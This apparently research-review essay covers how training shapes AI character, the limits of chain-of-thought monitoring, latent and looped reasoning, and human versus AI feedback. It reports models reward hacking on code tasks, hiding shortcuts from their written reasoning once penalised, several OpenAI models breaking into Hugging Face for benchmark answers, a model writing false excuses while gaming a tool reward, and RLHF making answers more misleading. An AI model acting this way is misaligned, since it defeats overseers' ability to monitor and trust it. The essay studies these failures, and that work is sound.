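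The solution for π* has the same form as Bayes's rule, which multiplies a prior probability by a factor for the evidence and then normalises the result. If the pretrained model spreads its probability over many characters, later training shifts that probability towards characters who would earn reward. The strictest version of this view holds that later training does nothing else, which Marks and colleagues think is somewhat too strong.

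Some of their evidence comes from odd remarks. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Training seems unlikely to have rewarded this, but a human shopkeeper might say it. Other evidence comes from inside the networks. Researchers studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after narrow training, and found a pattern of activity that strongly controlled the malice. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. A separate group found an internal direction that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters, which also exists in pretrained models.

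Marks and colleagues are unsure how fully this explains a model's behaviour. The network may be a neutral simulator, with no goals except those of its characters. It may instead have its own goals and use the Assistant as a mask. Or training may add a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for example to keep users engaged, even though no single character has that aim.

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a message in which a user tossed a coin to choose between a probability problem and a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's message instead of replying as the Assistant. It made the coin land on the side that led to the probability problem 88% of the time, and on the other side 1% of the time. Across many such tests, the pretrained version usually gave the two results about equal odds. Later training had evidently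 affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues do not think such observations settle which account is right.

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without imitating humans, as AlphaGo Zero showed. Marks and colleagues give two reasons it may not have done so in assistants. Later training may mostly draw out abilities the model already has, and adapting a ready-made character is simpler than building an agent from scratch. They cite mixed evidence on whether later training adds new abilities. Models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, but small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire new skills.

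Marks and colleagues think the kind of later training matters as well as the amount. Adapting a character might stop being the simplest solution if developers trained models for work unlike anything people do, such as interpreting genomic data directly or operating hundreds of factories at once. But new models also learn from text about earlier chatbots, so they could keep a stable, familiar character that is based increasingly on previous AI systems and less on people.

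### Why Byrnes expects imitation to lose its influence

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that today's language models are mostly fine, and attributes this mainly to imitation. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will be different. He thinks that, in practice, an AI can only found companies or invent new sciences by imitating skilled people or by searching for actions that achieve its goals. He calls the second method consequentialism.

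He thinks systems built to search in this way are ruthless by default, because they use any means available. A rule against lying becomes a rule against getting caught lying. People avoid this because evolution gave them social instincts, but nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent into an AI. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), his longer treatment, predicts that without a conceptual breakthrough, future AI will be "not even 'slightly nice'".

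Byrnes uses a thought experiment to support the claim that imitation cannot go far enough. Millions of AI systems are sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans invented language, science and industry without any outside training data. To do the same, the AI systems would have to decide which new ideas to keep, and he argues that they would have to base that decision on whether the ideas achieved something. Over the centuries, this selection would dilute the influence of pretraining.

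The earlier example roughly illustrates how such dilution could happen. Suppose developers train in rounds, and after each round they measure the penalty from the newest model instead of the original. Each round changes the model only modestly, but nothing pulls it back to where it started. Even at β = 1, the probability of the non-human method rises from 2.7% after one round to 60% after five and 99.6% after ten.

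Byrnes expects companies to pursue this kind of AI because the market for it would be enormous. He also expects competition to favour systems that are more determined and willing to bend rules, since these systems will have to work on their own while adversaries try to manipulate them.

A commenter on the essay objected that models might also imitate the way people invent things, including their social instincts. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the process by which that person learns. If Byrnes is right, training on more examples of human work would not solve the problem.

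Events since February have weakened Byrnes's position somewhat. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reports that a model with a pretraining loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Language models have therefore gone well beyond existing human writing in at least one field, which counts against the idea that they must stay close to human data. But OpenAI also uses a great deal of reinforcement learning, and Byrnes allowed that someone might get language models past human data by making them more consequentialist. His argument depends heavily on how much of a model's ability comes from each stage of training.

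### How much each stage contributes

The leading developers do not publish how they divide their computing between pretraining and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek said it spent more than 10% as much on the later training of V3.2 as on pretraining. A 2025 forum comment in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimated that reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining for xAI's Grok 4 and possibly for GPT-5. But *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, expected it to become a sizable part of spending in 2026 or 2027. These figures suggest that reinforcement learning made up between about a tenth and a half of the total for 2025 models, but they are too rough to show its share at the end of 2026.

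Results are a better guide than spending to how much each stage of training influences a model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Developers can therefore compare models with similar losses to see how much improvement came from elsewhere. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had almost equal losses, about 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning.

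Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, made a similar comparison with 19 open-weight reasoning models. He estimated that, for a given pretraining loss, their capability scores rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. About half of the progress (plausibly 35–75%) therefore came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' models.

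Byrnes wrote that language models get their abilities almost entirely from pretraining. These figures make that hard to accept if ability means test scores. He could reply that later training only draws out what pretraining put there. Pachocki (2026) takes a similar view in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describing other methods as mostly harnessing the intelligence that pretraining creates. The gains seem to depend on what developers train for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on several measures around when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. It found no acceleration on a programming test with unusual restrictions, possibly because developers had not trained for those conditions.

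Pretraining itself has recently improved much faster. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.8 would take five years at the old rate and less than nine months at the new one.

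Much of the acceleration may have been OpenAI catching up, in which case it may not last. The LessWrong user gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it. He thinks the earlier, flat part of the curve suggests that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models.

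General capability indices do not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning.

The new figures are good evidence that imitation of text is still an important source of progress and that reinforcement learning has not replaced it, but they do not show that OpenAI's finished models are becoming more human-like. OpenAI measured the loss before reinforcement learning, so the figures do not reflect how far later training moved a model from its pretrained version. It also measured the loss on computer code, which is weak evidence of how well a model matches human conduct. Even for ordinary prose, the reading studies found that models with lower losses can be further from human expectations.

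Kaplan's article raises a related concern about using pretraining loss to limit AI development. As oaoage summarises it, a cap on loss could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. The cap would slow pretraining, which trains models to imitate human text, but leave developers free to expand reinforcement learning.

### Whether a trained character carries over

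In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) used older Claude models to test whether good character carries over to new situations. After they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. But training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score without improving its results in separate audits.

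This is roughly what the persona selection model predicts. Giving good advice and understanding the reasons for a rule are both evidence of a good character. But correct answers to one type of test question could come from many kinds of character, including one that has merely learned what the test rewards.

Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the persona selection paper in February 2026, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* that December. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement from inside Anthropic, while Kutasov and colleagues report particular experiments on older models. Both can be right, since a method tested in those experiments also failed to generalize.

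Lindsey's observation is still hard to explain with the persona selection model. If one character governed everything an assistant does, a change in that character should appear in every context. Narrow changes suggest either that training created a local habit without changing the character, or that the character controls less of the model's behaviour than the theory implies. Better training examples might correct a local habit, but they would help much less if the behaviour comes from a part of the model that imitation did not shape.

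## Reasoning written in human language

If good character does not reliably carry over to new situations, developers need another way to notice misbehaviour, such as reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This works only while the model does its difficult thinking in words that people can follow, and both training and cost pressure can lead it to stop doing so.

### Why models write their reasoning down

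*Why OpenAI's Astra could make AI doom harder to prevent* gives the example of a problem in which Alice has 12 apples, gives away a quarter of them and buys five more. A model that reasons in writing writes that a quarter of 12 is 3, that this leaves 9, and that 9 + 5 = 14. A single pass through the network might handle those three steps, but a long proof can need more steps than the network has layers.

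In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got an OpenAI model to write out notes by adding "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic questions. Its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% with no further training. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies, warns that these early notes deserve limited trust, because training pushes them to look helpful and harmless like any other output. Newer reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to think at length before they answer. They use the notes as working memory, so people have a better reason to read them.

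*CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper on this kind of supervision, tested whether GPT-4o, an older model, could catch a stronger reasoning model cheating on programming tasks. On two common kinds of cheating, GPT-4o caught 95% of cases when it could read the stronger model's reasoning and 60% when it could see only the actions and outputs.

Written reasoning also helps after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, to get the answers to a benchmark test, according to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*).

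The amount of text is already a problem. A single security test of an Anthropic model produced about 100 million tokens of reasoning, according to *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), an article on how hard AI has become to understand. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 5,000 hours to read it. Developers therefore use other models to do most of the reading.

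### When the words and the computation differ

Written reasoning is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer. Text can be readable without being faithful. For example, when Claude explained how it had added two numbers, it described the schoolbook method, which it had not used.

Anthropic researchers tested this more systematically in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

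These figures look bad for supervisors, but a model can follow a hint in one step without writing anything down. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished between notes that justify an answer and notes that a model uses to find it, as it must when a task is too hard to do without them. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, say that their team at Google DeepMind helped move the field away from the belief that written reasoning is often unfaithful.

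The distinction is convincing, but it means the value of written reasoning depends on how much a model can do without it. After Astra's release, according to Semafor, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the model seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". As models improve, written reasoning becomes optional for more tasks.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an unusually clear experiment on what happens when training doesn't reward readable reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, skipping the usual step of training on examples of good answers. The model earned rewards for correct final answers, as judged by automatic checkers, and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. The content of the reasoning didn't affect the score.

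R1-Zero's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese, which were both prominent in its pretraining data. A step written in either language could lead to the same answer and so earn the same reward.

DeepSeek wanted a model that people could use, so it built a second one, R1. It first trained this model on thousands of readable worked solutions. During reinforcement learning it then added a reward for consistent language:

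language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

If the user asks in English and 900 of the 1,000 words in the model's reasoning are in English, the language reward is 0.9. DeepSeek reported that this reward caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance" but made the reasoning more readable. A later version of the paper, published in *Nature*, reports a test on a smaller model with seven billion parameters. Without the reward, the language of the model's reasoning became less consistent during training. With it, language consistency held steady, mathematics scores were about the same and programming scores were slightly lower.

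This directly measures what Leike calls a performance tax, because the two runs differed only in the reward for language. The loss was small, and DeepSeek accepted it because users prefer reasoning they can read. R1 later scored 79.8% on the mathematics competition, more than R1-Zero, though it had also received more training. However, the experiment covers only part of what supervisors need, because a text can be entirely in English and still be unclear or describe something other than the real computation.

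### Familiar words with unfamiliar meanings

Bronson Schoen has read a lot of unedited model reasoning for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems. In a podcast that Techno 之王 summarises, he said that some words became far more common during training than they are in ordinary English, including "craft", "vantage", "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade". He estimated that they kept roughly their English meaning about a third of the time, and otherwise he could not tell what they meant. In one case the phrase "disclaimer illusions" appeared in the middle of a mathematics problem, and the model carried on with the problem. "Craft" was easier to interpret because it tended to appear where the model moved from private reasoning to composing its answer.

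Schoen argues that nothing in training requires the reasoning to be standard English, so models develop shorthand, as people do in notes to themselves. His figures are one reader's impressions, but they fit the R1-Zero result.

If such passages are useful shorthand, forcing models to write plainly will lower their performance. If they are mostly clutter, plain writing could leave performance unchanged and even save tokens. Arun Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, cut the unreadable parts out of models' reasoning and found that accuracy fell by 53%. Yet when he had models attempt the same question repeatedly, the less readable attempts were no more successful. The first result suggests that the passages are useful, the second suggests that they are not, and the small performance loss that DeepSeek measured is compatible with either.

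### What happened when Google penalised the reasoning

DeepSeek scored the language of the reasoning, not its content. A developer might also want to penalise reasoning that mentions cheating. *CoT Monitoring*, from OpenAI, tested this and found that a little of this training made the model more capable and better behaved, but with more of it the model kept cheating and stopped mentioning it. The paper suggests that developers might have to accept a "monitorability tax" by leaving the reasoning out of the score, even where scoring it would improve the model in the short run.

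Google did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Talk of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while solutions with the features of a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

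If the model had taken 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently, a 26% increase would bring the total to 126, with 46 of them (36.4%) silent. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while acknowledged ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The estimate is rough because Google inferred the 26% from features that tend to accompany shortcuts. But anyone who judged the run by the words in the reasoning would have thought it a success.

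In a comparable Google run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning, the talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### The pressure to use fewer words

Customers usually pay for each token a model generates, including the reasoning, and Kahn reports that many businesses are complaining about their bills. Developers already let customers spend less by limiting how much a model reasons. Google Cloud offers settings from "minimal" to "high", though "minimal" is not available for Gemini 4 models, and recommends "low" for large numbers of simple tasks.

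The length of the reasoning is itself a problem, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once and each new token takes more computation when more tokens precede it. A technique called Prefix Sliding keeps the original prompt and the last several thousand tokens of reasoning but discards many of the tokens in between. Developers also have a commercial reason to hide their models' reasoning, because competitors can train their own models on it.

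Words also carry much less information than a model's internal state. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens conveys at most about 17 bits with each token it picks. Inside the network, the same step might involve a list of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. Much of that is probably redundant, so the useful difference is smaller. Even so, a model that writes a word discards most of what it had computed, including alternatives it had not yet ruled out.

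David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, take this further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for computation. "More efficient mechanisms of thought surely exist", they write, and an AI that learns from its own experience could discover them. It might think in symbols or in continuous numbers.

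They also worry that a model trained on human reasoning will inherit human errors. A model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To do better, either model would have to test its ideas against the world. This second argument is more about the ideas in the training text than the language, since Newton replaced older physics while writing in Latin.

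Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to prove theorems in ways quite unlike a human mathematician's. But AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language that people designed and a program can check. Few other kinds of work have a checker that makes the reasoning behind an answer unimportant. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a move away from human ways of thinking may make AI harder to interpret.

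### How latent reasoning works

Researchers at Meta published one of the first methods for reasoning without words in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao and colleagues, 2024). They named it Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought".

An ordinary model ends each pass through its layers with a list of numbers. It converts them into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, and converts that token back into a list of numbers as the input for the next pass. Coconut skips the token and feeds the final list of numbers straight back in as the next input. It repeats this a set number of times, then returns to text for the answer.

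A pretrained model can't reason well without words unless it is trained to, so the researchers first trained the model to write every step of worked solutions in English. They then replaced the first written step with latent steps, while still scoring the model on the remaining text. In later stages they removed the second written step, then the third, until the model reasoned without words.

The tests used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. The table compares the method with ordinary written reasoning, counting each latent step as one token.

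| Task | Accuracy, written | Tokens, written | Accuracy, latent | Tokens, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 42.9% | 25.0 | 34.1% | 8.2 |
| Simple logic | 98.8% | 92.5 | 99.8% | 9.0 |
| Logic that requires planning | 77.5% | 49.4 | 97.0% | 14.2 |

Latent reasoning was much shorter than written reasoning on every task, but less accurate on mathematics. It did best on the planning task, in which the model has to find a path through a network of invented facts. A written step commits the model to one direction, but the researchers found signs that a latent step could keep several possible next steps open and drop the bad ones later.

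Suppose a model uses 6,000 tokens to reason about a question and 500 to answer it. At $10 per million tokens, that costs 6.5 cents. If latent steps cut the reasoning to a third, as they did in mathematics, and each step costs as much as a token, the price falls to 2.5 cents. Over 100 questions, the customer saves $4 but gets about nine more wrong answers, so switching to latent reasoning is worthwhile only if each wrong answer costs the customer less than about 45 cents. On a task like the planning test, latent reasoning would be both cheaper and more accurate, and a customer would keep written reasoning only to be able to read it.

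Recurrent depth, the looping design reported in Astra, is less radical because the model still writes a token after each set of loops, so the hidden work doesn't continue through a whole chain of thought. Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a recurrent-depth model with 3.5 billion parameters that looped 32 times on average during training. They reported that extra loops improved its results on reasoning tests, sometimes dramatically.

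Raschka, who writes about how language models work, thinks people have exaggerated the novelty of looping. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model, runs its 22 layers twice, so it is roughly equivalent to a 44-layer model without the extra parameters. This example also complicates the economic case for looping, because running 22 layers twice takes about as much computing as running 44 layers once. Looping in this form mainly saves memory. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing, but savings that large have to come from using a smaller model or writing fewer tokens.

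### Whether leading models use it

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* was the first report that Astra used recurrent depth. Kahn writes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Mills writes that OpenAI disputes The Information's report and denies that Astra thinks in a hidden layer. OpenAI also told her that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional. Kahn's and Mills's accounts seem to conflict, but both could be true if Astra loops only a few times.

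Pachocki said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth means the longest chain of operations that have to happen one after another before the model produces a token. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* tentatively estimates from this that Astra uses three or four loops, and describes the figure as reassuring because a model that shallow still needs written notes for complex problems.

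The reassurance is incomplete. The same essay mentions a low-confidence estimate that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can do tasks twice as long without written reasoning. If so, a model twice as deep could do tasks about six times as long. Repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones, so the gain from looping should be smaller.

Researchers also disagree about how many operations a model can perform in sequence without passing through words and still count as relying mainly on text. Fabien Roger sets the limit at 100,000. A pass through GPT-3 takes about 400, so a model of that depth could loop 250 times without exceeding the limit. Geoffrey Irving thinks this limit is far too high. Experts in the theory of computation have told him that limiting depth restricts what a system can do only if the limit is very low.

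Greenblatt is concerned about what comes next. He points out that Pachocki's statement would still be true of a model that OpenAI could easily set to loop many more times. An ordinary model has a fixed number of layers, so a developer who wants more has to train a deeper model, which costs more. A looped model might need only a little further training to loop more times. It is uncertain whether many loops would be worthwhile. According to an AI-written literature summary in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the largest looped model published by July 2026 used only two loops.

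There is much less evidence about other companies. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应*, a Chinese news report on Pachocki's response, says that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been discussing similar techniques, but gives no source. Even if this is right, neither company has necessarily released a model that uses them. From the developers' own statements, we can conclude at most that Astra does somewhat more computation between words than older models, and that OpenAI has not replaced written reasoning with the kind Coconut uses.

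Astra's reasoning is nevertheless harder to monitor than its predecessor's. In its safety overview, OpenAI says that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. It also says that Astra behaves better overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks. Astra may therefore write less incriminating text partly because it misbehaves less, but OpenAI treats the decline in monitorability as real.

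### Why written reasoning may last

A pretrained model already reasons in words, and latent reasoning has to start from there. When Hao and colleagues trained Coconut without gradually replacing the written steps, it scored 14.4% on school mathematics, below the 16.5% the same model scored with no reasoning at all. R1-Zero was trained without a reward for readability and still wrote mostly in recognisable human languages.

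Reasoning in words is also faster to train. When a model learns from an existing document, it can process every position at once because the words are already there. It has to compute latent steps in order, because each depends on the one before. *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, a reader's summary of Shah's views, reports that he expects monitoring of written reasoning to last about four more years, partly because of this advantage. The advantage is smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model has to generate its answers token by token anyway. If reinforcement learning takes a growing share of computing, the difference in training speed between written and latent reasoning will shrink.

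Developers also need to find out why a training run has gone wrong. Techno 之王 reports that in one accident at Apollo, a model learned that it earned extra reward for calling the wrong tool. It did so 100 times in a row and wrote a plausible excuse each time. The excuses were not faithful, but a researcher reading them could see what the model kept doing and how it justified it. With latent reasoning, the researcher would have had only the tool calls. Being able to read the reasoning helps the developer itself, so this benefit should survive competition better than benefits that go to the public.

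Customers are a weaker safeguard. DeepSeek made R1's reasoning readable partly to please them, but several companies now show customers a summary instead, which can be readable even if the original reasoning is not. Techno 之王 describes a comparison in which a model's complaint that a task was annoying appeared in the summary as excitement at a challenge. Customers who rely on summaries may not notice if the original reasoning deteriorates.

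That leaves the developers' own policies. OpenAI calls preserving the ability to monitor reasoning a core goal of its research, though one of its job advertisements mentions preparing to lose that ability. Pachocki has written that such monitoring is becoming less effective, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *An Alien Mind*. Kim reports that Pachocki attributes this partly to models' growing ability to control how they word their thoughts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that rivals might go further even if OpenAI held back, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

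Rules could reduce that risk. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which Pachocki co-wrote, recommended that developers measure and report how well people can monitor their models. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, they report this to the EU's AI Office, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) goes further, asking companies to publish the hidden depth of all their general-purpose models, including internal ones, that are at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. Companies would also explain how they decide between performance and legibility. Outside evaluators could check the figures by interviewing staff, without seeing the designs. Each company would give up some commercial secrecy, but it would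 learn whether its competitors had kept their models' reasoning readable, and would have less reason to abandon readable reasoning out of fear that they already had.

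## Human feedback and its cheaper replacements

In the early 2020s, people usually provided the score in reinforcement learning by comparing a model's answers. Developers have since shifted much of this work to AI raters and automatic checkers, which cost far less. The change has already made some models' reasoning harder to read, as DeepSeek found with R1-Zero. On some tasks, though, human approval is a worse standard than a simple program's check, and on others nobody has found a good replacement for it.

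### How comparisons become a score

The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and uses these numbers to predict which of two answers a rater will prefer. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe the usual method, in which only the difference between the two numbers matters:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) are the same method with different sources of feedback. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a rater will pick answer A over answer B. That probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A's is higher by 1, and 88% if A's is higher by 2. Training penalises the reward model by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it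 gave to the rater's actual choice. If it gave A 88%, the penalty is 0.13 when the rater picks A and 2.13 when the rater picks B.

If 60% of raters prefer A, the average penalty is lowest when A's number is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the other answer's. The number reflects how often people prefer an answer, and the formula doesn't account for whether the answer is true.

Training on human preferences can turn a small bias among raters into a large one in the model. Suppose raters prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a dull correct one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and the pretrained model is equally likely to give either. With the usual penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, training raises those odds to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, the wrong answer becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely as the correct one, so the trained model gives it 98% of the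 time.

### AI raters

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, was the first major attempt to replace human raters with a model. In the first stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a list of principles, and was then trained on the rewrites. In the second, a model used the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and its choices helped train the reward model. People still made the comparisons for helpfulness, but for harmlessness they wrote the principles and left the individual judgements to the AI.

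Lee and colleagues compared AI feedback with human feedback on the same task, which Anthropic had not done. They asked PaLM 2, a Google model, to choose between two summaries of a Reddit post or two replies in a conversation. The order of the answers affected its choice. When they swapped the two answers, the smallest version of PaLM 2 chose the same position again in 56% of cases and the largest in 18%. They therefore asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

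They then trained one model on the AI's choices and another on people's, and had human evaluators judge both. The baseline in the table is a model trained only on examples of good answers.

| Human evaluators' verdict | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred its summary to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| Preferred its helpful reply to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| Judged its reply harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

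The evaluators had no clear preference when they compared the two trained models directly. Both models wrote longer summaries than the baseline. Correcting for length reduced their win rates over the baseline from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%, so more than half of each model's lead seems to have come from length. Switching to AI raters did not remove the bias toward longer summaries.

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI comparison cost 6 cents and a human one 67 cents. The gap has since widened. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives 2026 prices of less than 1 cent for an AI preference and at least $1, sometimes more than $10, for a human one. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost less than $1,000 from a model and at least $100,000 from people.

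The textbook describes human data as noisy but low in bias, and noise is easier to fix than bias. If raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority of nine will be right 90% of the time. Asking the same AI nine times may only repeat the same mistake, which training can then magnify, as in the example above. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares the textbook's title, describes research on combining many biased AI judgements with a small number of good human ones. The textbook recommends that beginners start with AI feedback, but predicts that larger projects will eventually add human feedback.

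### Automatic checkers

In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used automatic checkers to train Tülu 3 and called the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model earned a fixed reward if its answer to a mathematics problem matched the known answer, or if it followed an instruction that a program could test. Two months later, DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero how much checkers alone could improve a model's reasoning. DeepSeek did not use a reward model for R1-Zero because the model being trained can learn to exploit one during a long training run.

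Developers now combine the methods. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, programs scored reasoning and agent tasks, and another model graded open-ended answers against criteria specific to each question.

Automated tests cost very little to run, but someone has to write them. Suppose an expert is paid $800 for a day spent writing a problem and its tests, and the model attempts the problem 10,000 times during training. The expert's work then costs 8 cents per attempt. Paying people $1 to judge each attempt would cost $10,000. The expert's cost per attempt falls further as the developer uses the problem for more training.

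### From judging answers to writing tests

Spending figures from 2025 suggest that developers were still buying a great deal of human work. In September, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on training environments. These are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of an online shop, in which an agent does tasks and a program checks the result. In October, Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to help train AI, said it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year. The first figure was only a plan, and neither separates spending on writing tests from spending on judging answers.

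Two research projects from 2026 show in more detail what the experts do. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists wrote 50 research problems with answers that a program could check. Such problems were hard to write because physicists can write the same formula in many ways, so the organisers had to rewrite questions to have numerical answers. Even after the final runs, they found two questions that had more than one acceptable answer because the conventions to use were not fully specified.

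Baig, Joren and Benton needed experts' judgements for *TASTE* because no program could supply the answers. Four AI safety researchers evaluated each set of research proposals, first alone and then in pairs. At the stated pace, this took about 90 hours of expert time for a finished test of 92 comparisons, or roughly an hour per comparison. By comparison, $1 buys three minutes from a rater who earns $20 an hour.

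Human work seems to be moving to people with rarer skills, and more of it goes into material that developers can reuse. These experts may not keep the work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts earn money by turning their knowledge into training data and so help to train their replacements. This is a prediction from an economic model, but a test keeps working after its author has left, so developers will need the same experts again only if they keep finding new things to test.

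### When approval rises and correctness does not

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes answers better or only more convincing. They used two small models, one that chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and one that wrote programs. People judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which, and earned more when they judged correctly.

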